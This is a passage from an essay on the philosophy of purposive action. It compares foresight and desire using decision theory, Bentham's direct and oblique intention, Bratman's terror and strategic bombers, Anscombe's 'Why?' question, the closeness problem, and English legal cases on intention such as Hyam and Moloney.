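# Foresight and Desire in Purposive Action

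## What foresight and desire are, and why they are hard to rank

Purposive action is behaviour that an agent carries out for the sake of some result. A person boils water to make tea, and a dog scratches at a door to get out. The agent usually desires the result and foresees it, meaning that it has some idea the action will lead to that result. Foresight and desire mostly occur together, but people also foresee effects of their actions that they do not want, and work for results that they do not expect to get. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since antiquity about which of the two makes an action purposive. The question matters in practice because courts, experimenters who study animals and engineers who build machines all have to decide what an agent was trying to achieve.

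### An open window

Marta works in a hot room above a busy street. She opens the window to cool the room, knowing this will let in traffic noise.

An outcome is a state of affairs that an action may bring about, so the cooler room and the noise are both outcomes of Marta opening the window. Foresight, or anticipation, means representing an outcome as a possible, likely or certain result of an action. Desire is a state that disposes an agent to bring about an outcome, whether or not the agent feels any longing for it. Marta foresees both the cooler room and the noise, but she desires only the cooler room.

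If the window sticks, Marta pushes harder, then tries the other window, then props the door open, and when the room is cool she goes back to work. This is striving, which is persistent effort toward an outcome. An agent who strives changes her means when something blocks them and stops when she reaches the outcome. Marta does not strive for the noise. If the street is silent that afternoon, she will not try to make it noisy.

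An agent aims at an outcome when she pursues it as an end or as a means to an end, even if she dislikes the means. Suppose Marta has to lift a sleeping cat off the sill to reach the window. She would rather leave it in peace, but she aims at moving it because that is a means to her end. The noise does nothing to cool the room, so it is a side effect, a result of an action that is neither the agent's end nor a means to it. Marta foresees both the disturbed cat and the noise and likes neither. They differ only in the part they play in cooling the room.

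Crossing foresight with desire gives four cells.

| | Marta desires it | Marta does not desire it |
|---|---|---|
| **She foresees it** | The room cools. | Traffic noise comes in. |
| **She does not foresee it** | The smell of last week's paint clears. She has wanted it gone for days but never thought of the window. | The draught blows a receipt behind the radiator. |

With the paint, Marta gets something she wants by her own action, but she did not open the window to get it. So wanting a result and bringing it about is not enough to make it an aim. The noise shows that foreseeing a result is not enough either.

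An aim may not always need both foresight and desire, because foresight comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes two cases. In one, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing it; he knows only that he is trying. In the other, a man intends to post his bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful he is, does not believe he will. Both men aim at something they do not expect. If foresight only means representing an outcome as possible, they have it, and they belong in the top left cell with the cooling room. If it means thinking the outcome likely, they lack it, and they are counterexamples to the claim that purpose requires foresight. Anyone who makes or denies that claim therefore has to say which meaning they are using.

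### Desire, belief and intention

The most widely held theory of desire already contains foresight, even though desire looks like the simpler notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) builds that theory up in two steps. The crude version is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, since a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. The revised version defines desire as a disposition to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring the thing about. Marta's desire for a cool room is then her readiness to open windows or doors, or do whatever else she thinks will help. This handles the stutterer, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to put desire first, because the definition now includes a belief about what actions lead to, and such a belief is foresight.

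Even the repaired version counts some states as desires when they are not. In Dennis Stampe's example, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and her nerves then make her serve that way. Her belief leads her to double-fault, though she has no desire to. Some philosophers answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that producing a double fault is not part of a fearful belief's function.

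Others define desire without reference to action, in terms of pleasure, the way something appears good, or desire's role in reward-based learning. They can point to desires that no action could serve, such as wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Defenders of the action-based theory tend to call these wishes rather than desires. Their narrower usage is more useful for studying purposive action, because a wish that doesn't dispose anyone to act can't explain what people do.

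Intention is the state of being set on an outcome or an action. If Marta decides at breakfast to air the room at noon, she intends to do so from then on, even though she does nothing about it for hours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, philosophers agree that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which Marta wants to move the cat. They disagree about what else an intention contains.

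Davidson at first explained acting with an intention as acting from a desire together with a belief that the action serves it. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends the view that intentions are such pairs. Michael Bratman objects that even a person's strongest desire need not commit her to anything. He thinks an intention is more like a plan, which a person keeps without reopening the question and reasons from about means, such as where to find the pole for the high window. David Velleman takes an intention to be a kind of expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. The man with the bills is a problem for Velleman's view because he has the intention without the expectation. One reply is that such a man intends only to try. That is not very convincing, since a man who tries to post his bills and fails has hardly done what he intended.

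### Direction of fit

Even if desire cannot be defined without belief, the two are usually distinguished by their opposite directions of fit. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) traces the idea to an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has tea on it and he buys coffee, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "tea" when the man bought coffee, the mistake is in the record. The two lists might be identical, but when the shopping list doesn't match the basket, the man has to change what is in the basket, whereas the detective has to change his list.

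Foresight, like belief, resembles the detective's list, while desire resembles the shopper's. If Marta opens the window and the room stays hot, her expectation was wrong and she ought to give it up. Her desire for a cooler room was not wrong, and the room still has to change to satisfy it.

Michael Smith tried to turn the image into a test. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the believer has a perception to the contrary, while a desire that it be so tends to survive the perception and dispose the person to change things. Sobel and Copp find exceptions to both claims. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win but stops wanting this as soon as the team begins to lose. Limiting the test to perceptions that the person accepts as accurate would exclude the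 driver's case but make the test circular, because accepting a perception as accurate is believing something, and the test was supposed to explain what believing is. Sobel and Copp see similar problems with versions based on how beliefs and desires *ought* to respond.

This weakens direction of fit more as a definition than as a rough guide, since Marta's expectation and her desire plainly respond differently to a room that stays hot. But the idea cannot put one before the other. In *Belief & Desire*, Petersson (2000), who defends the explanation of action by these two states, makes this point with an automatic pilot. Its programmed map and destination are parts of one steering system, and both work as causes in the same way, by making the rudder react to signals from outside. Petersson suspects that the phrase "direction of fit" owes its appeal to a norm, associated with David Hume, that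 reason may criticise a person's choice of means but not her ultimate ends.

### Putting numbers on the two

Decision theory separates foresight from desire more sharply, by giving each a number of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act *a* as a weighted average over its possible outcomes *o*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

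Here P(o|a) is the probability of the outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how strongly the agent favours it. Theorists often read the probability as the agent's own degree of confidence. On that reading, foresight enters only through P and desire only through U, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose option A has a 0.9 chance of a result worth 10, option B has a 0.5 chance of a result worth 16, and failure is worth 0 in either case. A's expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B's is 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the agent chooses A. If A's chance of success drops to 0.7, its expected value falls to 7 and the agent switches to B. The agent also switches to B if the chances stay as they were but the value of B's result rises to 20, which raises B's expected value to 10. The first change is in what the agent foresees and the second is in what it wants, but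 both lead to the same behaviour.

A is the better choice as long as B's result is worth less than 1.8 times A's, because 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.5. The choice depends only on the two ratios, and an onlooker who sees only the choice cannot tell which ratio changed. It also makes no sense to ask which factor contributed more to a product, because the product is zero if either factor is zero.

A cleverer set of choices can separate foresight from desire. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs a method that Frank Ramsey sketched in the 1920s. The method starts with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the agent, such as that a coin lands heads. An agent who prefers sun to snow is then offered a choice between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails". If she is indifferent, she must think heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise she would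 prefer the option that gives sun the better chance. Ramsey can then use this even chance to find prospects that she values halfway between others, and so construct a scale of desire.

Her other beliefs then follow from her rankings. On a scale where sun is 1 and snow is 0, if she ranks "sun if the train is late, snow if not" equal to a prospect at 0.7, her confidence that the train will be late is 0.7.

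Bradley stresses that the method presupposes that the agent chooses by expected value, which Ramsey himself thought was only a useful approximation to the truth. So we can infer foresight and desire separately from choices only if we have already assumed how the two combine. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, even that assumption is not enough, because the same preferences fit more than one set of probabilities if the utilities are adjusted to match.

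Expected utility also leaves out the distinction between a means and a side effect, which the window example made plain. It assigns a single number to each whole outcome, such as "cool and noisy". A neighbour who loves traffic and merely tolerates the draught might give that outcome the same number as Marta does. Asking both of them about "cool and quiet" would reveal that their tastes differ, but no such question would separate the noise from the disturbed cat, which Marta also dislikes.

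### Three questions and four answers

Much of the disagreement about which comes first comes from running three questions together.

One question is what sets behaviour going. Aristotle considered thought and appetite as answers in *De Anima*, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces in English. He argued that thought alone does not move anyone, since a person can know medicine without healing. Appetite does not fully account for movement either, since people who resist temptation have the appetite and do not act on it. He settled on appetite as the source because thought never produces movement without it, while appetite can produce movement against calculation. But he added that no animal has appetite without imagination, so the desire he ranked first already involves a form of representation.

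The cause of an action cannot settle what makes an outcome intended. Suppose Marta's discomfort in the heat caused her to act. That discomfort led to both the cool and the noise, but she intended only the cool.

The remaining question is what an observer should look for first. The order of discovery need not follow the order of causes, just as a doctor may start with the fever even though the infection came first. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, starts from a triangle of belief, desire and behaviour: a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. He holds that talk of wanting and thinking is false where a single mechanical account covers all the behaviour. This rules out saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at 68 degrees and "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it, since everything it does is explained by a switch that closes at 66 degrees and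 opens at 70. Such talk is appropriate for an animal that gets food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many different sights and smells, if its movements have in common only that each was a likely way to get food. An observer who follows Bennett therefore looks for a pattern across many episodes and infers belief and desire from it together.

Four answers recur in the literature on whether foresight or desire is more basic. The psychologist McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, held that striving is basic and foresight merely guides it in detail. A second view, associated with William James, is that anticipation is basic, because the idea of a result calls up the movement that produces it. A third is that both are needed, as in Bennett's triangle and in animal experiments that test separately for knowledge of what an action causes and for the current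 value of the result. The fourth is that what matters is a structure that neither supplies, such as the commitment in Bratman's plans or the order of reasons a person gives when asked why she is doing what she does. Some of these answers are compatible because they explain different things. McDougall was explaining what drives behaviour in every living thing, down to the simplest animals, while Bratman was explaining what it is for a person to have settled on doing something next week.

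## Outcomes that are foreseen but not aimed at

When Marta opened her window, she expected both cool air and traffic noise, but she aimed only at the cool air. Anyone who explains purpose by foresight has to say how the two results differ. Jeremy Bentham distinguished such results in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called a consequence *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. He called it *obliquely* intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but that prospect was not one of the causes.

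Bentham illustrated the distinction between direct and oblique intention with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded while they were hunting stags. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, the death was unintentional. If he shot at a stag, seeing that he was as likely to kill the king, the death was obliquely intentional. If he hated the king and shot for the pleasure of destroying him, the death was directly intentional, and the intention was *ultimate* because the prospect of the death was enough to motivate him by itself. If he wanted to rob the body, the death was still directly intentional, but the intention was *mediate* because the prospect of the death motivated him only as a means of robbing the king.

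In the stag version, the stag is Tyrrel's target and the king's death a side effect because only the stag's death gave him a reason to shoot. His degree of confidence cannot explain the difference, since he thinks both deaths equally likely. Bentham still counted both kinds of outcome as intentional, and lawyers have argued since about whether to follow him. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, thought the label unimportant because everyone has to recognise some such distinction.

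### Two bombers and three tests

The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Michael Bratman's description of two pilots who both want to win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to terrorise the population by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a lot and concluded that destroying the plant is still worth it. Both pilots know that children will die, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend the deaths.

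Philosophers mostly use such pairs to argue about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that people may sometimes knowingly cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Bratman set the moral question aside and asked only about the psychology. The two questions need separating, because knowingly causing a harm as a side effect can be as wrong as aiming at it. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create orders for graves. She holds that both groups are murderers, though only the gravediggers aimed at deaths.

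Bratman's tests come from his view that intentions work like plans. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he stresses that plans guide and coordinate what people do later, so intending an outcome should affect the rest of a person's planning.

The first difference is that an agent has to work out how to bring about an outcome he intends. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, which means finding out when the school is full and which bombs will bring down the roof. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill the children, even though he knows he will kill them.

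Intending an outcome also rules out plans that would prevent it. Suppose each pilot could order a troop movement that would bring some military advantage but would also lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber would have to reject the movement or give up his raid, because the two plans conflict. Strategic Bomber could order the movement and still bomb the plant, and he would probably be relieved that the school was evacuated.

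Finally, an agent adjusts his conduct to secure what he intends. If the children move to another building overnight, Terror Bomber changes his target and Strategic Bomber does not. Foot's examples fit this test. The driver of a runaway tram steers away from five men towards one. If that man survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver does not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. A judge who frames an innocent man to calm a mob needs the man dead, so if the hanging fails, the judge must find another way to kill him.

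This third test in effect tests for striving, and Bennett doubted that it separates the bombers as cleanly as it seems to. Strategic Bomber also works hard to stay on a course that ends in the children's deaths. He evades the air defences, repairs his bomb sight and overcomes political resistance to the raid. His course differs from Terror Bomber's only at the end, and if the deaths are certain, nothing will happen that requires an adjustment. Bennett was attacking the moral weight of the distinction, and his point has some force there. It is a weaker objection to the psychological distinction, because the two men differ in what they *would* do if the children moved, even if the children never move. But an onlooker may see no difference in their behaviour until something goes wrong.

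Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story leaves out too much about what the pilots believe. If they agree about what each raid would cause, it is unclear why Terror Bomber chooses the school. If they disagree, Strategic Bomber might also have bombed the school had he shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. This is a problem for anyone who wants the case to explain why one raid is worse. A small change to the story is enough to answer the narrower question of whether foreseeing an outcome is sufficient for aiming at it. Suppose Strategic Bomber also believes that the deaths will spread terror and shorten the war. He may still be flying only to destroy the plant, in which case he will still bomb it if he learns that the school is empty. He now foresees everything about the deaths that Terror Bomber foresees, including their usefulness, without aiming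 at them. So even certain and complete foresight is not sufficient for aiming.

### Choosing the whole package

However, Strategic Bomber weighed the children's deaths before choosing a raid that would cause them, so he may seem to have intended them. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, develops this thought into a puzzle of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The first is that a rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it. The second is that a rational person who takes a side effect into account when deciding on an action decides to bring that side effect about. The third is that people intend whatever they decide to do.

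Gilbert Harman gives up the second claim. In his view, a decision covers only the end and the means, and the agent merely believes that the rest will follow. Rozeboom responds with the example of a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but because the choice makes him uncomfortable, he treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than something he decides. He has not really made up his mind. Rozeboom concludes that a proper decision includes being willing to accept its downsides, which he compares to giving consent.

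Bratman gives up the third claim instead. He holds that a decision ends deliberation over the options that came before it, whereas an intention guides what the agent does next. The children's deaths were part of what Strategic Bomber decided to accept, but they do not guide what he does afterwards. Rozeboom agrees, though he thinks Bratman still needs to explain why people reliably intend some of what they decide on and not the rest. He suggests that people who are deliberating already have a conditional intention towards each option, of the form "I will do this if I decide to", and that decisions and intentions develop from these in different ways.

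The same example of the two pilots is also a problem for Velleman's view of intention as a self-fulfilling expectation. Strategic Bomber expects to kill the children, and he can see that his commitment to the raid will cause their deaths. As Bratman later argued, such a view seems to imply that he intends to kill them. Its defenders need a further condition to exclude side effects from what an agent intends, and it is hard to see how foresight alone could provide one.

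### Why "desired" is too crude a word

A desire for the deaths may not be what distinguishes Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber, because Terror Bomber may hate what he is doing. He would gladly lower the enemy's morale without killing anyone if he knew how, just as Strategic Bomber would gladly spare the school if he could. A dental patient doesn't want the drilling for itself either, yet she books the appointment and holds her mouth open for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life while regretting the disfigurement.

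Asking which news would please the pilots does little to show whether they aimed at the deaths or only foresaw them. Terror Bomber will be glad to hear that many civilians have died, because he needs their deaths. As Bennett pointed out, Strategic Bomber will be glad too, because a report of few deaths would suggest that his bombs had missed the plant.

"Desire" can also have a wider meaning. Foot says that people may regret a means in itself and still desire it for the sake of the end. In this thin sense, Marta wants to move the cat and the patient desires the drilling. But the only ground for saying that the patient desires the drilling is that it is her means to a sound tooth, so we cannot use the desire to identify the drilling as a means.

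In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff describes a man escaping from London who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester, the last place he wants to be. If he chose the flight because Manchester offers his best escape route, he intends to go there. If he simply took the first plane available, he doesn't, though he dislikes Manchester just as much and is just as sure he will land there. Duff's test is whether the action would fail without the result. If the plane landed in Luton instead, a man who took the first plane would still have got out of London, so his action would have succeeded.

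An English court tried to defend the use of the word "want" by saying that a traveller who knows he will end up in Manchester, but isn't aiming to get there, still wants to go there in the sense that he boards voluntarily. Duff replies that in this sense people want every consequence they are certain of, which removes the distinction between desire and foresight.

People can also want a side effect. One of Duff's examples is a man who opens a factory in an area of high unemployment because labour there is cheap, knowing that he will benefit the unemployed. He might want this benefit and be delighted by it, but it is not his aim. Foreseeing and wanting an outcome is therefore not enough to make it an aim. The person must also act because of that desire and the belief that the action will satisfy it.

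### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) finds this connection in the order of a person's reasons. On her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense of asking for the person's reason for acting. Her main example is a man pumping water from a source that he knows somebody has contaminated. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the tank of a house, and he is filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer describes more of what he is doing, and together they lead from the means to the end.

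The pump also clicks as he works, and his arm throws a moving shadow on some rocks. If someone asks him why he is making that noise, he may answer that he hadn't noticed it, or that he had noticed it but wasn't pumping to make it. Either way, the noise is outside the series. He could have made it part of what he was doing, for example by pumping in rhythm to amuse himself.

In another version the man knows that the water is poisoned, but he is only doing his usual job for his usual pay. He moves his arm in the same way and foresees the same deaths. Asked why he is moving his arm, he would this time answer that he is working the pump to fill the tank and earn his wages, with no mention of poisoning anyone. Anscombe did not think this makes him innocent. She also denied that he could make the poisoning unintentional by a private act of mind, such as telling himself that he means only to earn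 his wages. His conduct has to fit his answer, and if he takes extra trouble to see that the poison reaches the house, he is no longer just doing his job.

Someone can intend each step of a plan without wishing for it. Terror Bomber can say that he is killing the children to frighten the population, and frightening the population to win the war. His answers include the deaths among his means, however he feels about them. This series of answers also connects three things that people call intention: a plan for the future, the further purpose with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe found it implausible that the word has a different meaning in each case.

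Her method works best when the person has one reason and gives it honestly. Suppose the factory owner has both cheap labour and helping the unemployed in mind, and mentions both. An ordered list of reasons will not show whether he acted on one or both. Davidson thought that the reason a person acts *on* has to be a cause of the action, which brings back something like Bentham's chain. A more practical way to find out is to ask what the owner would have done if labour had been more expensive, or if everyone in the area had already had work. An observer who distrusts the owner's answers can also use this test.

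### How close is too close

So far it has been easy to tell the result aimed at from the one only foreseen, since a plant and a school are different buildings. Foot raised a harder case, in which a fat man leading a party of cavers gets stuck in the mouth of the cave. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. If they used it, they might claim that they never meant to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thinks this claim is ridiculous and that anyone who relies on the distinction should reject it. But she admits that the line is hard to draw. If anything very close to what is aimed at counts as part of the aim, some criterion of closeness is needed.

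Bennett showed that the difficulty applies even to Terror Bomber. To distinguish the two pilots, he asked whether each would have called off his raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else we suppose the pilot believes.

If the pilots give up only the belief that people will die, Terror Bomber still thinks the raid will lower morale and Strategic Bomber still thinks it will destroy the plant, so both go ahead. If each pilot also revises every belief that his causal beliefs connect with the deaths, both call off the raid, since Strategic Bomber will reason that if nobody died, the bombs can't have hit the plant. The pilots choose differently only if, besides that belief, they revise just their beliefs about the effects of the deaths. Terror Bomber then expects no fall in morale and doesn't fly, while Strategic Bomber still expects to destroy the plant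 and does.

Bennett then applied the same test to a finer detail of Terror Bomber's plan. Suppose Terror Bomber had believed that the civilians would lie broken and motionless until the enemy surrendered, and then get up unharmed. He would still have flown, because his plan needs them only to *seem* dead for long enough. By the test that distinguished him from Strategic Bomber, he therefore does not intend their deaths. Bennett thought this result absurd and believed it would extend to every irreversible change. An arsonist who wants the insurance money needs his building to be ashes only until the company pays, so by the same test he does not intend to destroy it permanently.

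Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that something has to produce the appearance of death. Terror Bomber produces it by killing people, not by using holograms or mind-altering drugs, so killing is one of his means after all. This is the simplest reply and it suits ordinary bombing, although Bennett might answer that the damage to the bodies produces the appearance, and that death only accompanies the damage.

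As Delaney concedes, it also fails in a case that Mark Johnston devised. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only video screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and he will surrender if they have. His opponents explode the weapons over small towns. Only the explosions change what the screens show, so the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender.

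One could add a rule that anyone who makes people appear dead, knowing that they will in fact be dead, counts as intending their deaths. Delaney rejects this rule because it adjusts the concept of intention to give the moral verdict people already want. If observers call a death intended because they disapprove of it, they cannot then explain their disapproval by saying that it was intended. There is some evidence that disapproval does affect what people call intentional.

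Delaney himself proposes that some results are so tightly bound together that an agent cannot intend one without the other. Either the attackers have a single complex intention, to explode the weapons and kill the inhabitants, or they have two intentions that no rational person could separate. Delaney admits that he cannot define "tightly bound", so he endorses closeness only with reservations. The second version has another problem: it makes the deaths an end of the attackers, even though they don't want the deaths for their own sake or for the sake of anything else.

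Looking for a firmer criterion, Duff imagines someone who decapitates a person to test a new guillotine and denies any intention to kill. It is clearer that the executioner intends to kill than that decapitation logically entails death, so the principle that whoever intends a result also intends whatever it logically entails is a weak basis for rejecting the denial. Duff then suggests that two results are inseparable if one cannot possibly occur without the other, but he is unsure about this. His doubt is justified, because if physical impossibility is enough, and no bomb could destroy the plant and spare the school, then Strategic Bomber intends the deaths as well, and the distinction disappears in the case it was supposed to explain.

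Harman suggested that an agent who has never distinguished between being dead and seeming dead thinks of them as one thing, and so intends both. This may well be true of most real bombers. But if Harman is right, a pilot could avoid intending the deaths by thinking of Bennett's distinction before he took off.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn gives up the claim that the agent must intend the harm itself. He asks instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement. Terror Bomber does this, whether his purpose is served by the victims' deaths or only by the appearance of their deaths, while Strategic Bomber does not. But Quinn's category also includes acts that many people admire, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Quinn answers a moral question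 about how agents use people, but leaves open the psychological question of what they aim at.

No reply has won general acceptance. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) describes the underlying worry that intentions are so fine-grained that hardly anyone ever needs to intend harm. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys several versions of the objection and argues that the strongest, a dilemma, remains unsolved.

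The problem is more serious for the moral doctrine than for the distinction between aims and side effects. A moral rule against aiming at death is of little use if a bomber can truthfully say that he aimed only at broken bodies. Someone who only wants to understand the bomber can accept this description because it correctly predicts what he will do. He will bomb again if the civilians get up and walk about, but not if they lie still. The distinction also still applies to the cavers, who aim to clear the opening and not to make the noise of the explosion, even if nobody can say exactly where clearing the opening stops and killing the man begins.

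These examples cannot settle whether an aim requires foresight, because every agent in them foresees what he is aiming at. On Bentham's definition, nothing can be directly intentional unless the agent foresaw it. Anscombe does much the same when she accepts "I was not aware I was doing that" as showing that her question does not apply, although Davidson's man with the carbon copies may be an exception. An aim does not, at least, require certainty. If Terror Bomber thought he had one chance in ten of hitting the school, he would still be trying to hit it, and would still have to choose his bombs, reject the troop movement and follow the children if they moved.

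## When foresight alone counts as intention in law and in blame

Strategic Bomber does not aim at the children's deaths, but he cannot clear himself by saying so, because he knew his bombs would kill them. Judges in cases like his have often said that people intend whatever they foresee, and in experiments many people with no legal training seem to say much the same. Both groups may be using the word "intention" to decide what he is responsible for rather than to describe his mind. If they are describing his mind, and doing so correctly, the distinction between aims and side effects fails in the cases where it matters most.

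### Holmes's reduction

Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, made the boldest case for foresight in *The Common Law* (1881). He removed the elements of murder one at a time and asked whether the crime was still murder.

Holmes began with malice, which in everyday speech means wanting harm for its own sake. Murder does not require it, since a man who shoots a sentry to free a friend is as guilty as one who shoots him out of hatred. Holmes then turned to intent, which he divided into foresight of the consequences and a wish for them that moves the person to act. He argued that foresight is enough for murder. Someone who leaves a newborn baby naked outdoors, where it is bound to die, commits murder even if he would be delighted for a stranger to find and save it.

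Foresight is a picture of the future that a person forms from what he knows about the present. Holmes thought courts could ignore whether a defendant had formed that picture and ask only whether he knew facts that would have warned a prudent person. Suppose a workman on a roof throws a heavy beam into a city street at midday and kills someone. If he knew the street was there, he knew enough for any sensible person to realise that people would be passing, so he is guilty of murder whether or not he thought of them. If he had good reason to believe that he was throwing the beam into a closed yard used as a rubbish heap, the death is an accident.

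Holmes justified this by arguing that the purpose of the criminal law is to prevent dangerous conduct rather than evil inclinations. He extended the argument to deceit in *Fraud, Malice, and Intent*, a later lecture in the same book. A seller who knows a buyer will act on his false statement is liable whether he wanted her to act on it or merely had private reasons for hiding the truth.

This argument is strong on liability but weak on intention. The person who abandons the baby lacks the wish, so by Holmes's own definition he lacks intent, and the example shows only that murder does not require intent. If his liability showed that foresight counts as intention, the workman's liability would show that thoughtlessness does too. But the workman never thought of the passers-by, and nobody would say that he intended to kill one.

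Holmes also had to bring purpose back for attempted crimes. A man who strikes a match beside a haystack may want to burn the hay or to light his pipe. Holmes accepted that the man's purpose matters, because it shows how likely he is to go on to do harm. Binavince (1963) makes a similar point in *The Theory of Negligent Offenses in the Anglo-American Criminal Law*. If someone shoots in another man's direction and misses, an onlooker cannot tell whether this was attempted murder or only an unlawful discharge of a gun unless he knows what the shooter was trying to do. Binavince also objects that a person who kills in self-defence meets every condition on Holmes's list. This objection is less damaging, since Holmes could have counted the attack among the circumstances.

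### Austin and Sidgwick on the word "intention"

Other writers argued that foreseen consequences really are intended. John Austin, who lectured on jurisprudence in London from the late 1820s, held that people will only their own bodily movements. In an example that Binavince quotes, a gunman wills the movements by which he raises the gun and pulls the trigger. The flight of the bullet and the victim's death are consequences, which he may intend but cannot will. For Austin, intending a consequence is simply believing that it may follow from one's action.

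Like Bentham, Austin counted some deaths as intended that were neither the killer's end nor a means to it. In his example, a man shoots at his enemy Styles, thinking it "not unlikely" that he will hit someone standing nearby, and kills that person. Austin says the man intends the bystander's death without desiring it.

Austin drew a sharp line between intention and carelessness, but he counted too much as intention. He held that a person intends a harm if he believes that it might happen. Suppose someone fires at a chalk mark on a fence beside a road. For Austin, he is merely rash if he is sure that the fence will stop the bullet, but he intends the injury if he suspects that it might not and that somebody might be passing. By the same definition, a careful driver who knows that every journey carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian intends to kill one.

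In *The Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it best, for exact moral or legal discussion, to count as intended all consequences that the agent foresees as certain or probable, because we cannot escape responsibility for a bad result we foresaw by saying we did not desire it. On his view, a man who lies under oath to save his father has a bad intention, even though his motive is good.

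Sidgwick therefore kept the difference between aiming and foreseeing but treated it as a difference in motive. He told motives apart as we can with Bratman's bombers, by what each would lead a person to do differently. For example, a prosecutor may hate a man whom he also sincerely believes to be guilty. He cannot stop hatred from being one of his motives for a prosecution that duty requires, but he can refuse to insult the man or take unfair advantage of him, because only hatred would lead him to do those things.

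Anscombe attacked Sidgwick's definition in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions but not for the bad consequences of their good ones. So her disagreement with Sidgwick was also largely about responsibility, and he could have conceded her point without changing his account of what goes on in people's minds.

### How probable is probable enough

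English judges had to choose a threshold for when foresight counts as intention, because murder in English law requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. Pearl Hyam wanted to frighten a Mrs Booth into leaving town because both women were involved with the same man. She poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and lit it, killing two of Mrs Booth's children. In 1974 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld Hyam's murder conviction, although she said she had meant only to frighten Mrs Booth.

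The judges disagreed about why. According to Duff, Lord Diplock saw no relevant difference between wanting an evil result and knowing that it is likely, because both show a willingness to produce it. Lord Cross thought an ordinary person would say that someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded street injures people intentionally, though he admitted a logician might object. Lord Hailsham denied that foresight of a probable result is intention at all. If it were, he said, a surgeon who knows that an operation will very probably kill her patient would intend to kill him, which is absurd.

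The surgeon is a hard case for any account that relies on foresight, since she may think death as likely as Mrs Hyam did. Neither of them aimed at a death. The operation succeeds if the patient lives, and Mrs Hyam would have succeeded if everyone had escaped the fire and Mrs Booth had left town. The difference in their guilt therefore cannot come from what they foresaw or from whether they aimed at death. They differ in why they took the risk, since the surgeon did it for her patient's sake and Mrs Hyam did it to drive away a rival.

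Lord Hailsham tried to find a difference in aims by saying that Mrs Hyam intended to expose the household to danger as a means of frightening Mrs Booth. That may be right, but intending to endanger people is different from intending to kill or seriously injure them, and later courts did not accept an intention to endanger as enough for murder.

### From evidence to virtual certainty

In *R v Moloney* (1985) the House of Lords moved away from using probability as the test for intention. Moloney had fired a shotgun at close range during a drunken contest with his stepfather over who could load faster, and he said it never occurred to him that he might hurt anyone. The judges quashed his murder conviction, holding that foresight of a probable death is only evidence from which a jury may infer an intention to kill.

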